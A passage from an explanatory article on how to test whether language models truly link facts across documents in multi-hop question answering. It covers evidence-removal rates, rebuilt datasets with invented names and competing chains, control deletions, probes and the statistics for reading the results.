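In three of the four chatbots that Bhuiya and colleagues tested, false paragraphs did more harm when they formed a complete chain than when they were unconnected. The exception was GPT-3.5. They also tested three open models from 2023 on the fake documents that Jiang and Bansal had used in 2019 to expose word matching. The documents did not lower the models' scores, which stayed level or rose by about a point. Models apparently no longer relied on such simple word matching, but Llama-2-13B still scored 44.2 F1 on the 2020 test's questions without the bridging paragraph, compared with 68.7 on a different set of complete questions.

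### Rebuilding a question

For the rebuilt dataset, which they call REALHOP-MuSiQue, Tao and colleagues started from the same 790 questions. Their illustration involves a man, a manuscript by his son and the museum that displays it. Language models did the writing, in these steps:

1. **Rename.** Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, his son's manuscript *River Notes* becomes *Winter Letters*, and North Museum becomes Harbor Museum. The question changes to match, but its structure stays the same.
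2. **Split some of the facts.** Instead of stating that Harbor Museum displays *Winter Letters*, the text may give the manuscript's number in an exhibition catalog, E7, and separately name Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7. At least half of the hops in each question, including the last, get this treatment.
3. **Add competing chains.** Evan Hale's nephew also wrote a manuscript, *Cedar Pages*, and West Museum displays it. Choosing the only museum with a manuscript no longer works, because there are two. The model has to find out which writer is the son.
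4. **Put the new sentences into the old passages.** The original text stays where it was, as background about other people.

The competing chains are either "Strict" or "Flexible". In a Strict chain, only the hop under test is wrong. If that hop is authorship, for example, the son might have translated a second manuscript that another museum displays. A Flexible chain may be wrong at a later hop instead, for example because the museum stores the manuscript but doesn't display it. The researchers drop a question unless every hop has at least one complete Strict chain.

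No sentence labels the competing chains as wrong, so an ambiguous relation could give a question two right answers. Two people checked 100 rebuilt questions for this and for errors in the correct chain. After a third person settled their disagreements, they rejected two questions, both because a pronoun referred to the wrong thing. The researchers finalized the dataset before they removed any evidence, so they didn't select questions for a high BNR.

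### From 27 to 94 percent

The table gives the range across the three models, in percent.

| | Original MuSiQue | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all documents | 86.1–88.7 | 68.5–83.5 |
| BNR | 25.2–28.9 | 93.9–95.0 |
| Correct answers that survive losing a gold document | 73.4–76.3 | 5.7–6.2 |
| Correct answers that survive a control deletion | 96.6–97.8 | 89.7–93.0 |

The average BNR rose from 27.4 to 94.4 percent. (The survival rates come from a slightly different selection of questions, so they don't add up to exactly 100 with the BNR.)

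Both columns show the same models. On the rebuilt questions, which need every hop, they linked documents well enough to answer 69 to 84 percent correctly, with at least one wrong answer in the context for every hop. A BNR of 27 percent on the original questions therefore can't mean that these models are unable to link documents, since they mostly didn't have to link them to answer those questions.

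Because the rebuilt questions are harder, the ones a model answers correctly might be an unusual selection. To check this, the researchers recalculated the BNR using only the questions that a model had answered correctly in both versions (between 482 and 599 of the 790), and it still rose by 67 to 70 points.

Part of the remaining increase is instability. On the rebuilt questions, 7 to 10 percent of correct answers became wrong when irrelevant text was removed, compared with 2 to 3 percent on the originals. Most of the BNR results rest on a single run for each condition, so a model that guessed right the first time and wrong the second would count as having needed the evidence. But this effect is small compared with a 67-point rise.

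When all the documents were present, the competing chains also misled the models, as the researchers intended. Between 64 and 70 percent of the models' wrong answers exactly matched the end of one of these chains, such as West Museum.

### Separating memory from shortcuts

A smaller study added the changes in stages. The researchers began with 80 questions but dropped seven because the question or the reference answer was faulty. In one of the seven, the model had to name the county that borders Bancroft's county, but several do. Of the remaining 73, 39 have two hops, 23 have three and 11 have four.

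| Version | Accuracy, six earlier models | Accuracy, 2026 models | BNR, 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 65.5% | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Rewritten with invented names | 58.8% | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| Rewritten, plus Flexible chains | 34.2% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Rewritten, plus Strict chains | 25.3% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Rewritten, plus both | 19.5% | 82.8% | 91.3% |

Rewriting the questions with invented names lowered the 2026 models' accuracy by only 2 points but raised their BNR by about 35 points. Adding both kinds of competing chain raised it by another 33. This suggests that about a third of all correct answers stayed correct after a removal because of memory, and another third because of shortcuts. Invented names alone would have brought the BNR close to 100 percent if memory had been the only cause, and should have changed it little if shortcuts had been.

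The middle of the table also gives a rough estimate of how often the models still answered correctly without one of the earlier documents, which the published averages don't show. An invented answer should appear only in the last gold document, so removing that document should always make the model wrong. This alone would produce a BNR of about 41 percent on these 73 questions. The earlier documents account for the other 59 percent of the weight but only 17 of the 57.9 points. By this calculation, the models still answered correctly about 71 percent of the time when one of the earlier documents was missing, even though they could not have remembered anything about the people. With both kinds of competing chain, the same calculation gives 15 percent.

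A very high share of answers stayed correct without the first document or any help from memory, which is similar to the result for NeoQA's fictional news. In the Evan Hale example, removing the sentence about the son still leaves the text saying that a manuscript is on display at Harbor Museum, and it may mention no other manuscript.

But the two steps of about a third are not a clean split between memory and shortcuts, for several reasons:

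- **New names also remove duplicate facts.** If another passage in the original repeated that Alan Reed's son wrote *River Notes*, it is no help with a question about Evan Hale. Some of the first 35 points therefore belong to duplicates.
- **The rewriting changes more than names.** It also splits facts into several sentences, so that the words of the question may no longer appear next to the answer. This could weaken a shortcut before any competing chain arrives.
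- **The rewriting may create a new shortcut.** The invented sentences sit in passages about real people and may stand out. A model could then find the answer by looking for the sentence that doesn't belong. The competing chains take this clue away, because their sentences are invented too, and some of the second 33 points may only repair what the rewriting introduced.
- **The order of the changes matters.** The study has no version with the original names and the new competing chains. If an answer could survive through either memory or a shortcut, blocking only one of them would leave it correct, and the study credits the whole effect to whichever change came second.

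The two older datasets with false chains are closest to that missing version, because they leave the real gold documents in place. Their BNRs of 43.5 and 48.9 percent are similar to the 57.9 percent for invented names alone. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different questions and different false chains. Still, neither change alone produced a BNR much above 50 percent, and only the combination exceeded 90 percent.

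The study's 73 questions are also too few to detect small differences reliably. Chance could easily produce the gap between Flexible and Strict chains, which is less than 2 points of BNR.

The accuracy columns show why a harder benchmark is not automatically a better test of linking. The six earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, lost 46 points of accuracy between the first row and the last, mostly because of the competing chains. They may have relied on shortcuts before, or they may have linked facts but confused the many similar ones. They answered too few of the rebuilt questions correctly for a useful BNR, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

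### CRiT-QA: the same two changes, but no removal

Two months earlier, *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) had also rebuilt MuSiQue questions with invented facts and competing chains. One of its examples of a shortcut resembles a removal test. A model was asked which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in, and the context included a paragraph about Greenfield, the seat of Hancock County, Indiana. The model answered "Hancock County", but when asked only where Dismore was born, it replied "Unanswerable".

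The dataset keeps the original questions, including any real names, and only the facts that follow are invented. A question about Dismore would still name him, but the documents would give him a fictional birthplace in a fictional county. A model that knows where the real Dismore was born has to set that knowledge aside, which it would not have to do for an invented person such as Evan Hale. For each hop, the dataset adds one chain that goes wrong at that hop.

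The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Context | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real gold paragraphs | 59.1% | 35.0% |
| Gold paragraphs with invented facts | 50.9% | 24.8% |
| Invented facts plus competing chains | 47.7% | 19.3% |
| No documents | 0% | 0% |

(Gemini's score in the third row is 44.3 percent in the paper's main comparison.)

Yun and colleagues attribute the first drop to the difficulty of overriding what a model remembers. The smaller loss in Tao and colleagues' study fits this explanation, because the question there had new names too and nothing in memory contradicted the documents. But that study also used newer models and a grader that accepted answers in different words, which could explain the smaller loss instead. A language model produced the new paragraphs, so awkward or faulty rewriting could also lower scores. Yun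 and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that the generated text has a recognizable style models could use as a shortcut.

The zero scores without documents show that no model can recall the invented answers. Neither those scores nor the drop in accuracy shows that a model needs every document, because the researchers never removed one gold paragraph and kept the rest. Competing chains lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only about 3 points in their test, but the chains may have mattered more than that suggests. In the 73-question study, they lowered the 2026 models' accuracy by 10 points and changed the BNR by 33.

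### Longer documents

Tao and colleagues applied their method to two more datasets. FRAMES links each question to the Wikipedia articles needed to answer it but doesn't mark the individual hops, so a language model had to propose them. On 81 of these questions, the three models scored 98 to 99 percent with a BNR of only 7 to 8 percent. After the questions were rebuilt, accuracy fell to 68 to 86 percent and the BNR rose to about 89 percent.

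Removing a hop from the original version meant deleting one quoted passage from an article of up to 24,000 characters, which may well state the same fact elsewhere. In the rebuilt version, the researchers deleted every sentence they had written for that hop. Some of the increase from the original version's low figure must therefore come from the more thorough deletion.

For the third dataset, they wrote 216 new questions and scattered the evidence through long texts from LongBench v2, a test of long-context reading. The prompts run from about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. The BNR was 96.5 to 98.1 percent, but the same three models answered only 27 to 41 percent of the questions correctly, so each BNR is based on fewer than 90 questions.

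They also gave this version to 16 models, whose scores ranged from 26 percent for Kimi K2.6 to 83 percent for Claude Opus 5. On the original LongBench questions, the same models all scored between 58 and 72 percent. The wide range remained when both versions used multiple choice, so it wasn't due to the format. The researchers measured the BNR for only three of the 16 models, none of them near the top. We therefore don't know whether Claude Opus 5 also fails when any one piece of evidence is removed, though it is hard to see how it could succeed when the facts are invented and there are several competing answers.

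### What counts as a failure

A BNR above 90 percent is weak evidence of what a model does when a document is missing because, as in the 2025 experiment, a reply that the documents are incomplete counts as a failure, just like the wrong answer "West Museum". The researchers counted how often wrong answers matched a competing chain when all the documents were present, but they report no such count for when documents were removed.

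Removing a document from the rebuilt MuSiQue questions may also break some of the competing chains, because it takes out the whole passage, and Tao and colleagues note that some of the competing sentences may be in it. A model might then face fewer wrong answers than intended, making a lucky guess more likely. About 6 percent of answers survived the removal, so this can't have happened often enough to matter much.

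The researchers also acknowledge that the BNR depends on how much text counts as one piece of evidence, on the grader and on the number of runs. They add that the rebuilt questions use artificial people and planned chains, which don't represent everything people ask.

The 27.4 percent on real questions is more relevant to someone whose search tool has missed a page, because the model may be able to recall the missing fact. But that figure combines the effects of recall, shortcuts and duplicates.

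## How to design a removal test and read its result

A few extra runs, planned before testing begins, make it much easier to tell recall, shortcuts and duplicate facts apart. None of the experiments described so far included all of these runs. The steps below are for a model that receives its documents in the prompt, and an agent that can search needs a further precaution.

### Choose questions with one clear first document

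Two-hop bridge questions, such as the one about the Aldern Museum, work best because they have one clear first document, which comparison questions and many longer questions lack. Yes/no questions and questions that name the possible answers are too easy to guess.

Someone should also read at least a sample of the questions, because the document a dataset marks as needed isn't always the one a reader would choose. In *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 600 questions from HybridQA, a dataset whose questions combine a table with linked Wikipedia passages. They asked three models, including GPT-5.5, to pick the one linked page needed for each question. In 18 percent of the usable responses, the model's choice differed from the dataset's. In one case, the model picked the page for Xavier University, while the dataset had marked the page for the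 university's football team. The researchers did not check whose choices were better, but if the model's page would have worked just as well, removing the marked page proves little.

### Make sure the fact is gone

Removing the museum page is no use if another document names the founder. The experimenter has to check the remaining documents for anything that links Hanna Reiss to the museum. Searching for her name isn't enough, because it will also turn up her biography, which is supposed to stay. One way is to search for the museum's name and its variants, then give a strong model the remaining documents and ask it to quote any sentence that identifies the founder. The model has to quote the sentence because it may know the founder from memory.

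The biography may also mention the museum, but removing the biography would take away the answer. The experimenter can instead drop the question or cut the sentence that mentions the museum. Cutting the sentence in every run, including the run with all the documents, ensures that the runs differ only in whether they include the museum page.

Some clues will remain in the other documents. For example, if a biography calls Reiss a collector, she is a likely founder of a museum built around a private collection. The experimenter should leave such clues in, because using them is one way a model can still answer correctly.

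### Run each question five ways

| Documents in the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| All ten | Finds the correct answers that could survive a removal |
| All except the museum page | The removal test itself |
| All except Reiss's biography | Shows how often the model is right when the text with the answer is gone |
| None | Shows how often the model can answer from memory |
| All except an unneeded document of similar length | The control deletion, which shows how many answers change after any deletion |

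The run without the biography is a useful addition to the closed-book run because it keeps the museum page. A model that can't recall who founded the museum can read her name there and then recall where she was born. It can't get the right answer by picking the only birthplace in the documents, unless Trieste also appears in another document.

Vohra and colleagues call the control a sham deletion. They tried it with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 64 HybridQA questions. The model answered each question three times with all the passages and three times without the marked one. For 59 of the questions, it also answered three times with the marked passage kept and a different one removed, chosen as the closest in length among those that did not contain the answer. On those 59, its answers were exactly right 96 percent of the time after the sham deletion and 15 percent after the real one. The drop was therefore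 caused by the missing content, not the shorter prompt.

The 81-point gap is much larger than an experimenter should expect from removing a first document. The removed passage in this study contained the answer, so it was the last hop. Vohra and colleagues had also picked these 64 questions because they were answered correctly with the passage and incorrectly without it in earlier runs, and they state that the result applies only to the questions they selected. On a broader set of their questions, accuracy was 29 to 31 points higher when the passage was present, although the other passages differed too. An experimenter who wants a typical survival rate has to choose the questions before seeing which answers stay correct without the document.

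Failed calls should also be counted separately from wrong answers. In this study, the researchers scored technical failures as wrong answers, and these affected 13 of 192 calls with all the passages but only 3 of 177 after the sham deletion. That imbalance is about large enough to explain why accuracy was 4 points higher after the sham deletion, though the difference could also easily be chance.

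### Keep length and position the same

Removing a document shortens the prompt and moves every later document up a place. Putting an unrelated document of similar length in its place avoids both effects. The control deletion should use the same kind of filler. If the filler for the museum page contains a birthplace and the filler for the control doesn't, only removing the museum page adds a competing answer.

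Many controls match the length of the removed text but not its position. Tao and colleagues matched length to within five tokens or 5 percent, whichever was larger, but their control could delete text from several places in the prompt.

The effect of position depends on how far the documents move. Zhang and colleagues gave models 18 documents and placed the two gold documents among the first six, the middle six or the last six. Moving both from the first six to the last six lowered the accuracy of Ministral-8B, a small open model, by 15 points on MuSiQue. Across the models, the gap between these thirds averaged 8 points, which is larger than several of the drops Huang and colleagues found after removing the first document. Moving the gold documents farther apart within the same third changed accuracy by only about 2 points. A shift of one place is therefore unlikely to change accuracy much,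 but reshuffling the documents between runs could.

When Zhang and colleagues put the gold documents in two different thirds of the document list, accuracy was usually close to the score for the worse third. Ministral-8B answered 30 percent of questions correctly with both documents among the first six, 19 percent with both in the middle, and 22 percent with one in each. If an experimenter always puts the museum page in a poor position, models that need it will give fewer correct answers before any document is removed, and a larger share of the correct answers may come from shortcuts. It is better to vary the positions from question to question but keep them fixed across the five runs of each question.

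### Fix the instruction

The same survival rate means different things under different instructions.

| Instruction | What the survival rate measures |
|---|---|
| Use only the documents | How often the model answers without full support, despite the instruction |
| Always give an answer, from any source | How often the model can reach the answer by any route |
| Abstain if the documents are incomplete | How often the model misses the gap or answers anyway |

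The experimenter should pick one and use it for all the runs with documents, or repeat the whole set under each. The experimenter should also count abstentions separately from wrong answers.

The closed-book run should ask the model to answer from memory, even if the other runs restrict it to the documents. Zhang and colleagues' prompt told models to use only the documents and to mark a question as unanswerable if the documents lacked the answer. Without documents, the models scored between 0 and 1.8 percent on two-hop MuSiQue questions, and the researchers conclude that the models' usual answers come from the documents and not from memory. But a model that knew every answer and followed this prompt would also have scored zero. Qwen2.5 7B scored zero in this test and 8.3 percent in Huang and colleagues' closed-book test, though differences in the questions and the grading may also have contributed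 to the gap.

Removing a document can also make a statement in the prompt false. In their MuSiQue prompt, Zhang and colleagues describe the 18 documents as covering the answer. That description is reasonable when the gold documents are present, but keeping it after removing one would encourage the model to answer.

Even one added sentence can change accuracy substantially. In another part of the same study, the researchers added a statement that the answer was in two particular documents. When the statement pointed to the right documents and both were among the last six, accuracy rose by 5 to 11 points, depending on the model. When it pointed to the wrong ones, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 38 to 19 percent on questions whose gold documents came first.

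### Probe for the missing link several times

A single response to the sub-question probe can be wrong even when the model knows the fact, or right by luck. It is safer to use three or four wordings, ask each several times, and decide beforehand how many correct responses count as knowing the fact. The grader should accept every reasonable form of the name. Zhang and colleagues estimate that looser grading would have raised their MuSiQue scores by 8 to 15 points, and a strict grader could similarly reject correct answers to the probe, so that known facts are counted as unknown.

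One of the probes should offer names, for example by listing the people in the remaining documents and asking which of them, if any, founded the museum. Hanna Reiss's biography is still in the prompt after the removal, so the model only has to recognize her as the founder, which may be easier than recalling her name unprompted. This probe also makes guessing easier, so the experimenter should keep its results separate from those of the other probes.

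The main runs need repeating too, especially those with a document missing. In Vohra and colleagues' study, Gemini gave the same answer all three times for 54 of 59 questions after the sham deletion, but for only 43 of 64 after the real one. Failed calls explain only part of this difference. A single run is therefore less reliable after a real deletion, which is the result the experimenter most needs to know.

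### Repeat with invented names, and keep the questions paired

Repeating the whole test with invented names, as in the fictional datasets, gives an estimate of how many questions the model still answers correctly without help from memory. The experimenter should change the names in the original questions rather than write new questions, so that the two versions differ as little as possible.

Each question should have one row of data containing its results from every run, every probe and both sets of names. The experimenter can then compare results for the same question across conditions, instead of comparing groups of questions that may differ in difficulty.

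### For search agents, block every other way to the fact

An agent with a search tool may find the removed fact in another source. If the museum page is missing, for example, the agent may find the founder's name in a newspaper archive or on a list of local museums. The experimenter therefore has to remove the fact from every source the agent can search.

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with WebDetective, a set of 200 questions with a controlled copy of Wikipedia. One question is who Kane Cornes's father is. In the intended chain, Kane's page names his brother Chad, Chad's page names his stepmother Nicole, and Nicole's page names her husband, Graham. (This doesn't prove that Graham is Kane's father, since brothers can have different fathers.) The researchers masked each of these names everywhere except on the page before it in the chain.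 Graham, for example, is named only on Nicole's page, so an agent can't find him by searching for other pages that mention him and Kane together.

A removal test would also mask Chad's name on Kane's page. Graham's name would still be on Nicole's page, but the model could no longer follow the documents from Kane to that page. A correct answer would then have to come from memory, a guess or a lucky search.

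Masking does not stop a model from recalling facts. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) originally wrote that success "guarantees full path discovery". The 2026 version of their paper drops this claim and gives agents credit for combining pages with facts they remember. The researchers discarded questions that Qwen3-235B could answer without evidence, but other agents may know different facts.

They also filtered the questions with a removal test, which required Qwen3-235B to answer correctly with all the evidence and fail whenever one piece was missing. Human reviewers examined about 450 questions that had passed the automatic checks and kept 200. They rejected many of the others because the evidence had logical gaps or did not address the question. A model's failure without a document therefore does not guarantee that the document belongs to a valid chain.

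An agent that gives up is also hard to interpret. Song and colleagues found that some agents stopped after a few failed searches even though the next page was available. These agents could not distinguish masked information from information they had not looked for yet. In a removal test, such an agent would seem to have detected the missing link when it had only stopped searching early.

### What 480 surviving answers could mean

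Suppose an experimenter follows these steps with 1,000 questions. The model answers 800 correctly with all the documents. Of these, 480 stay correct without the first document and 776 stay correct after the control deletion. The survival rate is 60 percent, compared with 97 percent for the control. Removing the first document therefore eliminates 40 percent of the correct answers, and about 3 percentage points of that could come from deletion in general or chance differences between runs.

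The closed-book run and the probes divide the 480 answers into three groups. Each group's count is easier to interpret next to the number of questions the model could still have answered correctly without the first document, so the table adds assumed figures for the original 800 questions.

| What the model knows | Correct with all documents | Correct without the first | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
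| The final answer (correct closed-book) | 260 | 240 | 92% |
| Only the bridge fact | 140 | 90 | 64% |
| Neither, as far as the tests show | 400 | 150 | 38% |

The 240 answers that are also correct closed-book suggest that the model remembered where the museum's founder was born. But a model that can produce "Trieste" from memory may still have read it in the biography. It may also have recalled that Reiss founded the museum and linked the two facts. If the model still answers correctly after the biography is removed too, it is more likely to have recalled the birthplace.

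**The 90 answers where the model knows only the bridge fact** probably don't all come from recalling that link and then reading a fact in the documents. If shortcuts, duplicate facts and luck work as often here as in the bottom row, they would have kept about 53 of the 140 answers correct anyway, leaving only about 37 of the 90 attributable to the recalled link.

Passing the probe doesn't mean the model uses the fact, either. Song and colleagues looked at wrong answers from agents that had found or could recall every fact in the chain. They gave each model only the relevant pages it had found and asked the question again. GPT-5 still failed on 18 percent of these questions and Qwen3-30B on 80 percent. Song and colleagues attribute these failures to models not using facts they can recall when asked directly.

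**The 150 answers in the bottom row** are the best candidates for shortcuts, but some may instead come from duplicate facts, lucky guesses or facts the model knew but the probes missed, including facts the experimenter never thought to ask about. Judging from its scores on WebDetective, OpenAI's o3-Pro answered about 14 of the 200 questions correctly without finding or recalling enough of the evidence to count as knowing it. Song and colleagues treat such answers as valid combinations of search and memory, but some could be guesses.

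The version with invented names can be used to check this group of 150. If about 38 percent of the answers in that version also stay correct without the first document, shortcuts are a good explanation for the 150. If far fewer do, the model may have known more about the real people than the probes showed. But renaming can also remove duplicate facts, so the experimenter would have to rule those out first.

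### How many questions are enough

If a survival rate *p* comes from *n* questions, its standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With a survival rate of 60 percent, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points for 800 questions and 5.1 points for 92, which gives 95 percent margins of about plus or minus 3.4 and 10 points. The smallest group in Qwen's 2025 results appears to have had 92 questions, so even a fairly large difference in that group could be due to chance. For an agent that answers half of WebDetective's 200 questions correctly, the margin is plus or minus 6.9 points.

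These margins are accurate only if the questions are independent. They are too narrow if 20 questions depend on the same museum page, or if the data combine several models' answers to the same question. To account for repeated questions, Vohra and colleagues kept all the models' answers to a question together when they resampled their data to estimate the margins.

### Answers that change in both directions

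Some wrong answers become right after a removal. Suppose a model first answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the removal makes 320 of those answers wrong but 40 of the other 200 right. Its overall accuracy falls from 80 to 52 percent, a net drop of 28 points.

When losses and gains are closer in number, they can almost cancel out in the accuracy figure. In one group of 92 questions from the 2025 experiment, the number of correct answers rose from 69 to 72. The model may have kept all 69 and gained three, for a survival rate of 100 percent, or it may have lost eight and gained 11, for a rate of 88 percent. The published accuracies would be the same in both cases.

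Tao and colleagues deleted random stretches of text, each a fifth of the context, from 100 questions in LongBench v2. The accuracy of Qwen 3.7 Max fell by only about 2 points, but on average 12 percent of its correct answers became wrong. Other answers changed from wrong to right, which offset most of the loss. The questions are multiple-choice, so lucky guesses probably account for many of the changes.

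McNemar's test, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare two prompts, is suited to paired results like these. If *b* answers go from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

If losses and gains were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur less than about 5 percent of the time. With 320 losses and 40 gains, the value is 216. With eight losses and 11 gains, it is 0.2. In that case there is no good evidence that accuracy changed, even though 19 of the 92 answers did. The control deletion shows how many changes to expect when nothing important is missing. If only a few answers change, an exact binomial test is more reliable than this formula.

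### A model can use a document that it doesn't need

Suppose the model has all the documents. It reads on the museum page that Hanna Reiss was the founder, finds her biography and answers "Trieste". The experimenter then removes the museum page. The model now gets the founder's name from its training, reads her biography and gives the same answer, even though it did use the museum page in the first run.

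A survival rate of 60 percent means that the model could manage without the first document in 60 percent of cases. It may still have used the document in those cases when it was present, and fallen back on memory or a shortcut only when it was removed. More removals can't rule out such a fallback, because each one changes the situation the experimenter wants to know about.

A lost answer is somewhat stronger evidence. If the model stops answering "Trieste" after the real removal but still gives that answer after repeated control deletions, something on the museum page affected the answer, possibly Reiss's name. But if the instruction allows abstention, the model may have been able to answer without the page and abstained because the page was missing.

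Changing the page is a better test of whether the model uses it. Every run could also include a biography of another collector, Karl Bremer, who was born in Graz. In one extra run, the museum page would name Bremer as the founder instead of Reiss.

| Without the museum page | With Bremer named as founder | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trieste | Graz | The model uses the page when it has it, and has another way to the answer when it doesn't |
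| Trieste | Trieste | The model relies on memory or a shortcut in both runs |
| Wrong or abstains | Graz | The model needs the page |
| Wrong or abstains | Trieste | The page helps in some other way, or the answers are unstable |

If 300 of the 480 surviving answers switched to the new birthplace, that would not show that the model had ignored the first document in those 300 cases. The added biography also puts a second birthplace in the context, so the simplest shortcut is less likely to work in any of the runs.

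In this test, a model that remembers the real founder may reject the edited page because it contradicts the model's memory, even though the model would have relied on the original page. Using invented people avoids this conflict, but the model then has no memory of them to fall back on, so the experimenter can only test whether it uses a shortcut.
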